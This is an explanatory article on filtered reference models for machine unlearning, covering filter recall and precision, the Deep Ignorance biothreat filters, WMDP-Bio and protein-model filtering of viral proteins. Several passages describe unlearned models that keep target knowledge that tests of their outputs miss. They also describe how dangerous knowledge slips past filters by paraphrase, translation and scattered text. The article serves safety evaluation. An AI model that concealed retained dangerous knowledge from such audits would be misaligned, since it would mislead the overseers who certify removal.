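# Leakage in filtered reference models: how ignorant is a language model trained without the target knowledge?

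## What a filtered reference model is and how a filter can fail

Machine unlearning is the removal of specified knowledge from a machine-learning model after training. Developers may want it because a person has demanded the deletion of their data, or because a language model has learned something that would help someone build a weapon. The facts or skills to be removed are the target knowledge, and a model that learned them and then went through a removal treatment is an unlearned model. To judge whether the treatment worked, researchers compare the unlearned model with one that never had the target knowledge. For a large language model, this means training a second model, the reference model, from scratch on a corpus from which a filter has removed the relevant text. Errors in the filter make the comparison less reliable.

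Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, call the ideal filtered model an oracle. It is trained on the original corpus after everything directly related to the unwanted capability has been removed. They reserve the term "reference model" for the original model, which still has the knowledge. No filter for web text is perfect, so a real filtered reference model only approximates the oracle.

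### Why a low test score is not enough

The obvious way to check for removal is to ask the model about the target and count the right answers. According to *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026), accuracy is still the most widely used measure, and a good method should lower accuracy on the examples the model should forget and keep it high on those the model should retain.

A score can fall, though, because the whole model is broken. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) reports a test in which a classifier was meant to forget 100 of its classes. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on the unwanted examples, cut accuracy on those classes to 1.5%. Accuracy on the classes the model was meant to retain also fell, to 11.4%, compared with 76.0% for a model retrained without the unwanted data. Testing the retained classes easily reveals damage this large.

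The right score on the target is harder to determine, because a model without the target knowledge rarely scores zero. *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports results on MUSE-Books, a benchmark for removing a set of books from a language model. The model trained on the books scored 59.40 on questions about their contents, and the model retrained without them still scored 29.15. One unlearning method, a variant of gradient ascent, lowered the score to 21.90. Only the comparison with the retrained model shows that this is too low, since a lower score would otherwise look like better removal. The unlearned model had also lost a good deal of other knowledge, scoring 37.20 on the retained material against 69.10 for the retrained model.

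A model may retain the target knowledge even when its outputs no longer reveal it. Lee and colleagues trained a small model of 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean (a token is a word or piece of a word), and an oracle of the same design on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's outputs in both languages, until the measured difference between their outputs was close to zero. Any test of its outputs would then have indicated that its knowledge of Korean was gone. But when Lee and colleagues trained both models on Korean text for 500 steps, the bilingual model learned the language much faster than the oracle. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. So the bilingual model's weights had retained knowledge of Korean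 that tests of outputs alone could not detect. Lee and colleagues found the same effect when the target was multiplication and division.

A model's test score can give a very different picture of its ignorance from the amount of further training on target text it needs to match an unfiltered model. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested models trained on a corpus with much of its medical text filtered out, then applied RMU, a common unlearning method that pushes a model's internal activity on target text in a random direction. In the 521-million-parameter model, filtering alone raised the loss on correct medical answers (a measure of how unlikely the model finds them) by 1.37 over an unfiltered model. Adding RMU brought the increase to 5.10, but the model needed only 1.4 times as much training to catch up as it did with filtering alone. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*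 (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found a similar pattern. When trained on medical text, an RMU-treated model's loss dropped almost at once, while filtered models improved more gradually. The gap depended heavily on the filter: at 1.8 billion parameters, a model whose filter had removed individual medical tokens needed 13 times as many tokens to relearn as the RMU model, while one whose filter had removed whole documents needed only 1.5 times as many.

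The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls the result an audit gap, because nobody can currently certify that a deployed model has lost knowledge rather than concealed it. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues that evaluators should therefore compare an unlearned model with a retrained one, in its internal representations as well as its answers. The retrained model, which was never trained on the target knowledge, gives them a baseline for absence on any test, whether it measures the number of questions answered, the pattern of internal activity or the speed of relearning. The baseline doesn't make a weak test stronger, so an unlearned model that matches it on quiz questions alone may still be concealing the knowledge, like the Korean imitator.

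### Exact retraining and filtering

In much of the unlearning literature, the never-trained model is easy to specify. In the standard setup, given in *The Unseen Threat* (2026), the training data consist of a retain set and a forget set. The original model trains on both, and the retrained model trains only on the retain set. The unlearned model should be indistinguishable from the retrained one.

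This works when someone has a complete list of what to leave out. *Not Every Subject Should Stay* (2026) studies a system that recognises how engaged people are from recorded clips. Every clip belongs to a known subject, so the researchers could drop all the clips of the chosen subjects and train again with the same architecture, preprocessing and optimisation. Any difference between the two models then comes from the missing clips or the randomness of training. Other researchers make the list complete by inventing its contents. The benchmark *PEBench* (2025) uses fictitious people and events, which cannot have appeared in a model's earlier training data. Its reference model is fine-tuned only on the retained part of that invented data, which avoids training a large model from scratch.

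A request to remove a capability doesn't come with such a list. Lee and colleagues point out that unlearning for privacy assumes that the retain and forget sets together make up the training data, whereas work on capabilities uses curated collections that illustrate the wanted and unwanted behaviour and need not match any particular part of the corpus. A few thousand medical papers can illustrate medical knowledge, but a model can also learn medicine from the news stories, forum posts, exam questions and novels in a web corpus. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment by targeting Korean, which came in a separate dataset. For most subjects, somebody has to find the documents first, and a web corpus is so large that this requires an automatic filter.

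Researchers tend to overlook this distinction once a filtered model is available for download. Ling and colleagues use one as their "retrained" model for biology, reasoning that the forget knowledge was absent from its training data. Researchers who leave out a known list of items can be sure of that absence because of how they assembled the data, but for a filtered web corpus it is an estimate and should be reported with an error.

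### Counting a filter's errors

Suppose the target knowledge is medicine, and 20,000 documents in a corpus of one million teach it. The counts below are invented, but the proportions are not unusual for a cautious filter.

| | Filter removes | Filter keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target text | 19,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Harmless text | 61,000 | 919,000 | 980,000 |
| Total | 80,000 | 920,000 | 1,000,000 |

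Filter recall is the share of all target text that the filter removes, here 19,000 of 20,000 documents, or 95%. The 1,000 target documents that remain are missed text. Filter precision is the share of removed text that was target text, here 19,000 of 80,000 documents, or about 24%. The other 61,000 removed documents were harmless, and the loss of these documents and the harmless knowledge in them is called over-removal. The pass-through rate is the share of kept documents that are target text, here 1,000 of 920,000, or about 0.1%. This rate can be tiny even when the filter misses 5% of the target text.

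Someone who runs a filter sees only the bottom row. They can estimate precision by reading a sample of the removed documents, about one in four of which was correctly removed. Recall is harder to estimate because only about one in a thousand of the kept documents should have been removed.

Builders often try to recover harmless text by running a second check on the documents the first one flagged. Suppose the second check returns 45,000 of the harmless documents to the corpus, along with 1,500 medical ones by mistake. Precision rises to 52%, and recall drops to 87.5%. The second check can't raise recall because it covers only flagged documents and so can't catch any that the first check missed. It can only lower recall or leave it unchanged.

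### The Deep Ignorance models

The main public example of such a filter comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the non-profit research group EleutherAI with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained a family of language models with 6.9 billion parameters each and released them with their unfiltered counterpart. The filter targeted what they call biothreat proxy knowledge, meaning biology that is harmless in itself but tends to accompany knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They wanted to make open models that resist tampering, and they say unlearning was not their focus, though they offer the models as a test-bed for it.

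Every model trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from DCLM, an English web corpus, deduplicated to about 410 million documents. The last 50 billion were used for annealing, a final stage of training on selected data. Half of this data was web pages, and the other half was academic papers, encyclopaedia articles and instruction-following examples. The builders included more science than is usual at this stage so that the unfiltered model would do well on the target and the effect of filtering would be visible.

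The filter starts with a blocklist. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract specialised keywords from 15,231 papers already labelled as target text, then confirm that each keyword was relevant on its own. To remove terms too common in ordinary biology, they kept only those for which target papers supplied at least 40% of the occurrences, which left 6,178. The filter flags any document containing two or more of these terms. This plain text search takes little enough computation to run on every document, and more than 90% pass without further review.

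A blocklist-only filter removes every document the blocklist flags. A two-stage filter sends those documents to a classifier, which is a version of ModernBERT (a small model for reading text) that O'Brien and colleagues trained on 198,184 labelled examples. Nearly all of the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so they added versions rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, plus a sample of web documents labelled by a larger model. The classifier scores each chunk of a document and removes the whole document if any chunk scores above a threshold. The conference version of the study, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), illustrates the process with three snippets. A line about Albert Camus contains no listed term, so the filter keeps it. Advice to cover one's cough contains a listed term, but the classifier lets it through. The start of a text on how to create a pathogen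 also goes to the classifier, which removes it.

The threshold is 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the filter removes even documents with low scores. The team also released a model that used a threshold of 0.5, which removed 2.02% of annealing documents, compared with 4.96% at the lower threshold.

Naming each model by its filters is safer, because the labels "strong" and "weak" are used inconsistently. In the main text, the "strong" model uses the blocklist-only filter at both stages of training, and the "weak" model uses the blocklist-only filter in pretraining and the two-stage filter in annealing. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the work, uses the labels the same way. In the list of released models, however, the "weak" model has the two-stage filter throughout. The list marks this model as one of those tested in the main text, but the main text describes the model with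 mixed filters and gives its download link.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Documents removed (pretraining / annealing) | Original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist-only | Blocklist-only | 8.42% / 9.36% | "Strong" |
| Blocklist-only | Two-stage | 8.42% / 4.96% | "Weak" in the main text |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | | "Weak" in the release list |
| Two-stage, threshold 0.5 | Two-stage, threshold 0.5 | 0.94% / 2.02% | "Extra weak" |

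There is also a reverse mixture, with the two-stage filter first and the blocklist-only filter in annealing.

This experiment is about as clean as filtering gets. EleutherAI stresses that the models share all their settings and differ only in their data, which allows causal claims about what the filter did. There are two small departures from this. The filtered models went slightly beyond one pass through their shorter corpus to reach the same number of tokens, so they saw some text twice. In the mixed model, documents that the classifier had cleared replaced the removed ones, to keep the amount of science in the annealing data about the same. These details matter less than which documents the filter removed and which it kept. The design supports conclusions about the effect of removing what this filter removed, which is different from removing the target knowledge.

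### Too much knowledge, or too little

A filter can leave a reference model with too much knowledge or too little. Leakage is target knowledge that reaches the model despite the filter, by any route. Leftover knowledge is what the trained model can still do in the target domain because of leakage. Over-removal leaves the model without knowledge that a model ignorant only of the target would have learned.

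O'Brien and colleagues chose to risk removing harmless text in order to miss less of the target text. Even the version of the filter that included the classifier discarded a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, and a programmers' exchange about protecting compiled code from reverse engineering. They acknowledge that their false-positive rates are probably high. Performance on general benchmarks still fell only slightly, which moved EleutherAI towards the view that underfiltering is the more common worry. That is a fair reading of broad averages, but a general-knowledge benchmark has few questions on the subjects nearest the target, where over-removal should do the most harm.

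Glarou and Jaggi ranked documents by medical content and removed the top 20% of the corpus by tokens. In their largest model, with about a billion parameters, loss rose by 1.27 on medical answers, 0.44 on biology, which they wanted to keep, and only 0.03 on other academic subjects. Yet after pretraining on about 20 billion tokens, the filtered model needed just 100,000 tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. Some of that speed may come from the model adjusting to the style of medical papers, so it doesn't prove that medical knowledge remained after filtering. But Glarou and Jaggi do argue that a model still learns target knowledge from the text a filter keeps, and that removing more text removes more of both the target knowledge and the knowledge one wanted to keep.

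The two errors do not cancel out. The imaginary filter in the table of counts discards 61,000 harmless documents and still leaves 1,000 medical ones, so a model trained on the remainder could easily have more knowledge of medicine and less of biology than it should.

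## Deciding what the model must not know

To calculate a filter's recall, a builder must first decide which documents count as target text. Suppose the target is ophthalmology and the builder runs one filter over one corpus. With invented counts, three definitions of the target give very different results.

| What counts as target text | Documents in the corpus | Removed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
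| Papers from a list of ophthalmology journals | 1,000 | 980 | 98% |
| Any document that states a fact about an eye disease | 4,000 | 3,200 | 80% |
| Any document that helps a model answer questions about eye disease | 10,000 | 4,000 | 40% |

The filter is the same in every row. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026), a paper on removing outdated programming knowledge, similarly argues that how researchers assemble the examples to forget determines what an unlearning method should remove and whether anyone can meaningfully evaluate it.

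### A list, a set of facts or a capability

The simplest target is a list of documents, like the forget set in exact retraining. A leak is then a listed document that stays in the training corpus. A blog post that explains glaucoma is a leak only if it is on the list, however much a model learns from it.

Under this definition, if training on the listed documents contributed to some useful skill, the correct reference model lacks that skill too. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", accepts this awkward consequence. For example, removing the ophthalmology journals might make a model slightly worse at reading clinical trials in general, and that would be the right outcome. A method that preserves the skill may be valuable, but it would count as suppression or editing in the paper's terms.

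A target can also be a set of facts. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) defines a removal request as a set of named entities. The model must forget everything it knows about them and keep its knowledge of all other entities. Any text that states one of the facts is a potential leak, including a novel or a translation. The builder also has to deal with facts that belong to two subjects. For example, the fact that diabetes can damage the retina is about both diabetes and the eye.

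The broadest target is a capability, such as diagnosing eye disease. *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models* (2025) distinguishes requests to remove a capability from requests to delete data. When the target is a capability, anything that improves performance is a leak, including veterinary articles, general pharmacology and practice at exam questions.

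For some capabilities, a filtered reference model makes no sense. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) limits its definition of unlearning to cases where removing a well-defined part of the training data gives a meaningful model to compare with. Its counterexample is edge detection, which an image model may learn from many different pictures. Ophthalmology is a mixed case. Many of its specialised facts probably appear in relatively few documents, but a model can learn how to reason from symptoms to a diagnosis from texts across all of medicine. A set of facts is therefore usually the most ambitious target that a filtered reference can support.

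### Facts a model can work out for itself

A physics textbook explains that a lens focuses light at a certain distance, and that adding a diverging lens moves the focus further back. An anatomy page explains that the eye focuses light on the retina. Neither text mentions short sight, but a model could combine them to work out, correctly, that someone whose eyeball is too long will see distant objects blurred, and that glasses with diverging lenses will help.

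In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) distinguish observed information from latent information. Observed information appears explicitly in the training data. Latent information is absent from the data, but a model can derive it from patterns it has learned. If the data say that Carlos is going to Susan's house on Thursday and that Susan lives in Philadelphia, a model can infer where Carlos will be on Thursday. Observed and latent information combine to form what they call higher-order concepts, such as knowledge of Marie Curie or skill at mathematical reasoning. They admit that the line between latent information and a higher-order concept is somewhat arbitrary.

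Researchers often call retraining from scratch the gold standard of unlearning. Bogen and colleagues put the phrase in quotation marks because retraining directly removes only observed information. Their example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contain no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, yet it can produce images that closely resemble him because people had shared their own photographs of the character. Since those photographs show Mickey Mouse, the example is weaker evidence about inference than it may seem. It better supports the conclusion that a list of copyrighted pictures was the wrong basis for deciding what to exclude if the goal was a model ignorant of the character.

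A wider boundary has its own problem, because it can remove far more than the target knowledge. For example, someone could try to stop a model drawing Spiderman by removing everything about comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form. Bogen and colleagues make the same argument about chemistry. A model could derive the formulas of toxic molecules from a high-school curriculum, but removing all of high-school chemistry to prevent this is probably too broad.

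Whether a derivable fact counts as leakage depends on what the model is for. If the filter is a safeguard, the fact counts, because how a model learned something dangerous hardly matters. A reference model is instead a standard for judging removal methods. The unlearned model also trained on the optics and the anatomy, so it can make the same inference about short sight. If the reference model couldn't, no removal method could match it without damaging permitted knowledge. It therefore makes more sense for a reference model's target to exclude facts that follow from permitted text. Facts that a model pieces together from fragments of target text the filter missed still count as leakage.

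One way to apply this rule is to give the permitted texts to people who know general science but no ophthalmology, and ask them the test questions. If they can work out an answer, the fact is derivable.

### Using a test as the definition

Many researchers avoid these decisions by adopting an existing test. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they do not try to draw a precise boundary, and instead use performance on WMDP-Bio as their target. This is a public multiple-choice test of biothreat proxy knowledge, written by subject experts. The choice is understandable because the test is ready-made and many other researchers use it to evaluate safeguards, which makes results easier to compare.

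If a test defines the target knowledge, anything that raises the score counts as a leak. Each question in WMDP-Bio has four options, so random guessing should score about 25%. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They had trained their models only until the unfiltered one passed 50%, so a model with the target knowledge scored only slightly higher on the full test than a rule that requires no biology.

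They responded by making two harder versions of the test. One keeps 868 questions, leaving out those that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other keeps 1,076 questions and scores each possible answer separately, so that the model can't compare them. Filtered models scored at chance on the second version. On the first, they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but a post-training safeguard called circuit breaking pushed scores even lower. Anyone who defines ignorance by the test would need to specify the version.

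A failed experiment in the same study shows that a test score can be a poor measure of the facts a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the target papers with false information, then trained filtered models on the results, expecting this to suppress the target knowledge further. Test scores often rose instead. The researchers suspect that biology-like text helped the models exploit shortcuts in the test. The false documents leaked target knowledge if the test defines the target, but they may have leaked none if the target is a set of facts.

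The opposite error, leaving part of the subject out of the filter, is harder to notice. The researchers took the blocklist terms from papers in a collection released alongside WMDP-Bio, and they used the same collection to measure how well the filtered models resisted relearning. Any part of the subject that the benchmark's creators overlooked could therefore be missing from the filter, the test and the relearning data. Bogen and colleagues add that multiple-choice questions don't allow the open-ended reasoning in which a model might use permitted information.

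### Moving the boundary in a protein database

In web text, the effects of a boundary are hard to separate from the errors of the filter that applies it. Protein databases make this easier because each sequence is labeled with its source organism. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) used these labels to move a boundary in steps.

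A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the ESM-2 architecture. The full corpus had about 49.5 million sequences. The target knowledge was viral proteins, and the researchers built four filtered corpora using increasingly broad filters, each of which excludes everything the narrower ones do.

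| Filter | What it removes | Sequences removed | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 3 | Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Tier 2 | Proteins from virus families that infect animals, plants or other organisms whose cells have nuclei | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Tier 1 | All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Tier 0 | All viral proteins and their close relatives | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

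Maiwald and colleagues used two still narrower groups, officially controlled pathogens and influenza A, only for testing. Even with labelled data, some cases needed a human decision. For the controlled pathogens, they added nine entries by hand because the official lists didn't match the database's names, and removed one false match. They also added three viruses that cause human disease but had no human host on record.

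Every model trained for the same number of steps, on about 315 billion tokens. The researchers tested the models on 5,161 viral sequences and 3,000 non-viral ones that they had kept out of training. Removing all viral proteins raised the loss on viral sequences more with each increase in model size, from 0.006 in the smallest model to 0.173 in the largest. The larger figure means the filtered model gave the correct amino acid about 16% less probability, on a geometric average. The loss on non-viral sequences changed by at most 0.008 in either direction at every size.

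A second test measured how well the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein. The score is the Spearman correlation between a model's ranking and the ranking from laboratory measurements. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the gain in correlation from the smallest model to the largest.

| Proteins tested | Unfiltered models | Models trained without viral proteins |
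|---|---|---|
| Viral (31 experiments) | +0.196 | +0.071 |
| Non-viral (186 experiments) | +0.232 | +0.231 |

The filtered models made about 36% of the unfiltered models' progress on viral proteins (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%) and 99% of their progress on other proteins. Larger filtered models still improved on viral proteins despite training on no sequence labelled as viral, but more slowly than the unfiltered models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found a similar pattern in language models. This makes small trial models a poor guide for choosing a boundary. The drop in correlation from filtering was statistically significant only at 650 million parameters and above.

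A third test used the models' internal activity to predict which distant parts of a protein touch each other. Filtering out viral proteins lowered the largest model's precision by 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and raised it by 0.6 points on non-viral ones.

### What an average hides

Most of the damage came from the retrovirus family. Retroviruses made up 18% of the viral test sequences (926 of 5,161), but among families with at least 20 test sequences, they accounted for about 77.5% of the total increase in loss in the largest model trained without viral proteins. The next family accounted for less than 7%. On the mutation test, correlation fell by an average of 0.124 across the 31 viral experiments. It fell by 0.342 on the six involving retroviruses, the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident of any drop, and by 0.018 on the nine involving the influenza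 family.

This is probably because the unfiltered models were much better at retroviruses than at any other viral family, so filtering could remove more knowledge. On influenza A, removing all viral proteins raised the loss of the 650-million-parameter model by only 0.008. The increase was small because the unfiltered model had gained little from the influenza sequences in its training data, not because the filtered model had more information about influenza than the average suggests. A reference model is of little use in areas like this, because a model that has forgotten everything would score almost the same as one that has forgotten nothing.

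Performance also fell mainly on the families that a filter removed. When Maiwald and colleagues excluded only some virus families, the 650-million-parameter model did about as well as before on most of the others. The apparent exceptions were mostly families with few test sequences, which makes their estimates noisy.

### What close relatives add

Tier 0 removes every viral protein and any protein similar to one, meaning that at least 30% of amino acids are identical over an alignment covering at least 80% of the sequence. The similarity rule removes about 1.9 million additional proteins, more than four for every viral one. These come from other organisms, so a filter that relies on labels alone would keep them.

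| Model size (parameters) | Loss added by removing viral proteins | Further loss added by removing relatives |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.0005 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.0007 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.012 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.036 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.086 |

Removing the non-viral relatives of viral proteins made no measurable difference in the two smallest models, but it increased the filter's effect by about half in the largest. The bigger models had evidently been learning something about viral proteins from these relatives. Whether this is leakage depends on how the target is defined. Tier 1 has no leak if the target is a list of viral sequences, but it left nearly two million leaks in the corpus if the target is the capability to model viral proteins.

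Removing the relatives seemed to do little harm, since the loss on non-viral proteins stayed within 0.006 of the unfiltered models' loss. But that average may not reveal worse performance on the relatives themselves. They make up about 4% of the non-viral corpus, so a random sample of 3,000 would include only around 120 of them, and even a serious decline on that group would hardly change the average. Testing the relatives separately would show whether there was one.

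Even with the widest boundary, a filtered model could regain part of the capability from non-viral data. Maiwald and colleagues gave the largest Tier 0 model extra training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. Its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which remained 0.091 ahead. Further training on the removed viral sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. The computing cost of this retraining rose with model size but was still under $80 for the largest model.

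Each combination of size and filter had only one training run, so chance in training could explain some of the differences between sizes. Training also stopped at 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2 models. The gap on viral proteins was still growing at that point, so longer training would probably make the effects larger.

### A specification for ophthalmology

Web documents have no equivalent of a species label, so a builder has to write down the boundary of the target knowledge before designing the filter. For ophthalmology, the boundary could read as follows.

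The target knowledge consists of facts that link a disease of the human eye to its causes, signs, tests, treatments or likely course. Any document that states such a fact, or makes a false claim of the same kind, is target text, whatever its language or genre. A document that only names a disease is not. The target excludes facts that a reader could work out from permitted text. It also excludes the ability to answer from a passage supplied with the question, which filtering does little to prevent. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained did well on biology questions when the relevant abstract was in the prompt.

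| Borderline document | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A physics chapter on how glasses correct short sight | Keep | The facts follow from general optics |
| An anatomy page that names the parts of the eye | Keep | It doesn't discuss disease |
| A novel whose hero has glaucoma, with no further detail | Keep | It only names the disease |
| A surgeon's memoir that explains how she removes a cataract | Remove | It describes a treatment |
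| A diabetes leaflet that explains damage to the retina | Remove | It gives the cause of an eye disease, even though its main subject is diabetes |
| A drug guide that lists glaucoma among a medicine's uses | Remove | One sentence about treatment is enough |
| A web page claiming that carrots cure cataracts | Remove | False claims can still teach a model the language of the subject |
| A veterinary article on cataracts in dogs | Remove as a close relative | Much of it would carry over to human patients |

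The veterinary article is not target text, so it doesn't count toward filter recall, and the builder should record its loss as over-removal. Training a second model with related articles like this one left in would show how much they contribute, as the comparison between Tiers 0 and 1 did for proteins. If the budget covers only one model, the wider boundary is safer for claiming ignorance, and the narrower one is safer for claiming that the rest of medicine is intact.

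The specification should also divide the subject into parts, such as diseases of the lens, the retina, the cornea and the eyelids. The builder can then report filter recall and leftover knowledge for each part, next to the unfiltered model's score. If the unfiltered model does little better than guessing on eyelid disease, a low score from the reference model is no evidence that the filter worked there.

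## How target knowledge gets past a filter

People who take steroid tablets for years are more likely to develop cataracts. Under the specification for ophthalmology, any document that states this is target text, because it gives a cause of an eye disease. Suppose a builder runs a two-stage filter with an English blocklist that includes "cataract", "subcapsular" and "phacoemulsification" (a common operation for cataracts). The filter should catch a journal article on the subject, which would use several of these terms, but it would miss every document in this table.

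| Route | Example | Why it gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | A newspaper column warning that years on steroid tablets can turn the lens of the eye cloudy | It contains no listed term |
| Translation | A German leaflet that calls the condition *grauer Star* | The blocklist is in English |
| Short mention | A long memoir with one line about an aunt whose asthma tablets gave her cataracts | It contains one listed term, and the threshold is two |
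| Scattered fragments | Hundreds of forum posts by people who take steroids for asthma and have had a cloudy lens replaced | No post contains a listed term or states the link |
| Machine-written text | Quiz questions on the side effects of medicines, written by an unfiltered model | The builder added them after running the filter |

These five routes affect any filter that screens text by subject. Some corpora also have leaks specific to them, such as misdated documents in a collection of old text.

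The evidence is stronger for some of these routes than for others. Experiments have shown that paraphrased and translated test questions escape common checks and still teach a model the answers. Experiments have also shown that a model can infer an unstated fact from scattered examples, but they used data built for the purpose. The claim that short mentions pass on target knowledge rests on argument rather than experiment. Machine-written text can contain reworded test questions, but it is an open question whether it can pass on facts it doesn't state.

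Much of this evidence comes from research on benchmark contamination, which occurs when test questions get into a model's training data. Developers usually detect contamination by comparing strings of text, while a filter for a reference model is designed to detect text about a subject. The two methods produce different errors, so the results only partly apply to filtered reference models.

### Paraphrase

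The standard contamination check looks for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) that a training document shares with a test question. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, describes a search for shared runs of eight tokens and acknowledges that the search won't find paraphrased or translated questions.

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used a language model to reword MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They then trained Llama 2 models on the reworded questions and options. The 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 54.8% to 85.9%. A search for shared 10-grams detected none of the reworded questions in a sample from three subjects, partly because the procedure reworded a question again whenever a contamination check still detected it.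 The models also trained on the reworded test 16 times, far more exposure than they would get from a stray newspaper column.

Yang and colleagues then compared several checks. Their own method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, to find the training items closest to a test question. It then uses a strong language model to check whether any of those items rephrases the question. The table gives the range of F1 scores across the three subjects. The score is high when a check finds most real matches and raises few false alarms. A perfect check scores 1, and random guessing scored 0.5.

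| Check | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Shared 10-grams | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings from Multi-QA BERT | 0.805 to 0.985 | 0 to 0.179 |
| Embeddings from multilingual BERT | 0.111 to 0.985 | 0.939 to 1 |
| Embedding search plus a language model as judge | 0.940 to 0.970 | 0.950 to 0.990 |

Embeddings alone were unreliable because they need a cut-off for similarity, and the right cut-off varied by subject. The language-model judge raised no false alarms, but half of the pairs in this test were real matches, which makes the task much easier than searching a corpus. The invented medical filter described earlier kept 919,000 harmless documents and 1,000 target ones. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, it would raise 9,190 false alarms, about nine for every target document, so a person would still need to read the documents it flagged.

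A blocklist is harder to evade than an n-gram search. It catches a sentence about subcapsular cataracts in any word order, and misses only paraphrases that avoid the subject's vocabulary. Unfortunately, a lot of writing for the general public does avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues dropped terms that are common in ordinary biology from their blocklist, so it favours specialist words over everyday ones. A good classifier might recognise a newspaper column written in everyday words as target text, but in a two-stage filter the blocklist doesn't pass the column on to the classifier. This follows from the filter's design, and the contamination experiments don't show how often it happens.

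In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for naturally occurring rewordings of test problems in the published training data of Olmo 3. They call a training item a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve a test problem, however different the wording. They found semantic duplicates for 75.9% of the problems in a set from CodeForces, a programming competition site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. They ran contamination checks published by several developers on these duplicates, and no single check removed more than 6.5% of them. Together, the checks removed 10.87% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.57% of the MBPP ones.

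Semantic duplicates can also raise scores on questions that have no duplicate in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues wrote four reworded versions of each of 125 problems from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and included them in a set of 10,000 training examples. They estimated that duplicates of any one MBPP problem occur naturally at the same rate, four in 10,000. They then tested three models on another 125 MuSR problems that they had not duplicated. Each model scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher than a copy trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the clean copy got worse during training. The reworded problems also made up a large share of the training examples, 5% in total.

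A builder who searches the corpus only for a test's exact questions could miss other text that raises the score. It is less clear that related text helps with factual questions. One method can solve many reasoning problems, but a column on steroids and cataracts doesn't teach a model what causes glaucoma. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on text that resembled MuSR problems without duplicating them, the scores barely changed.

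Reworded facts do turn up in training data. Yang and colleagues found rewordings of 76 of the 14,042 MMLU questions, or 0.5%, in part of FLAN, a widely used collection of training examples. One question was about which meat goes in a Reuben sandwich, and the matching training example described the sandwich as containing corned beef. The true number is probably higher, because they checked only the closest match for each question. Spiesberger and colleagues found semantic duplicates of 75.9% of the CodeForces problems in the Olmo 3 corpus when they checked the top 100 matches in each training dataset. The closest match alone was a semantic duplicate for 28.4% of the problems.

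A builder could search for the newspaper column by writing out a sample of target facts in plain language, retrieving the 100 closest kept documents for each, and having a language model judge whether any of them states the fact. Doing this for a whole corpus would take a lot of computation. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight H100 processors to embed 260 gigabytes of text, which included only 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data. But a random sample of the kept documents would be enough to show whether plain-language paraphrases are common.

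### Translation

English corpora can contain text in other languages, so a builder can't assume that one has no German leaflets. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) estimated how much foreign text was in six corpora used to train supposedly English models. They ran a language classifier on every line, except in the largest corpus, C4, where they used the first 50 million documents. Their estimates ranged from 300,000 to 406 million tokens per corpus, and web-crawled corpora had the largest shares. Even C4 contained foreign text, although its creators had already used a classifier to remove it.

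The largest foreign language made up only 0.05% of the training data for T5, a model trained on C4. But 0.05% of the 500 billion tokens on which O'Brien and colleagues pretrained their models would be 250 million tokens. Only a small part of that would concern any one subject, and O'Brien and colleagues' corpus may be cleaner or dirtier than C4.

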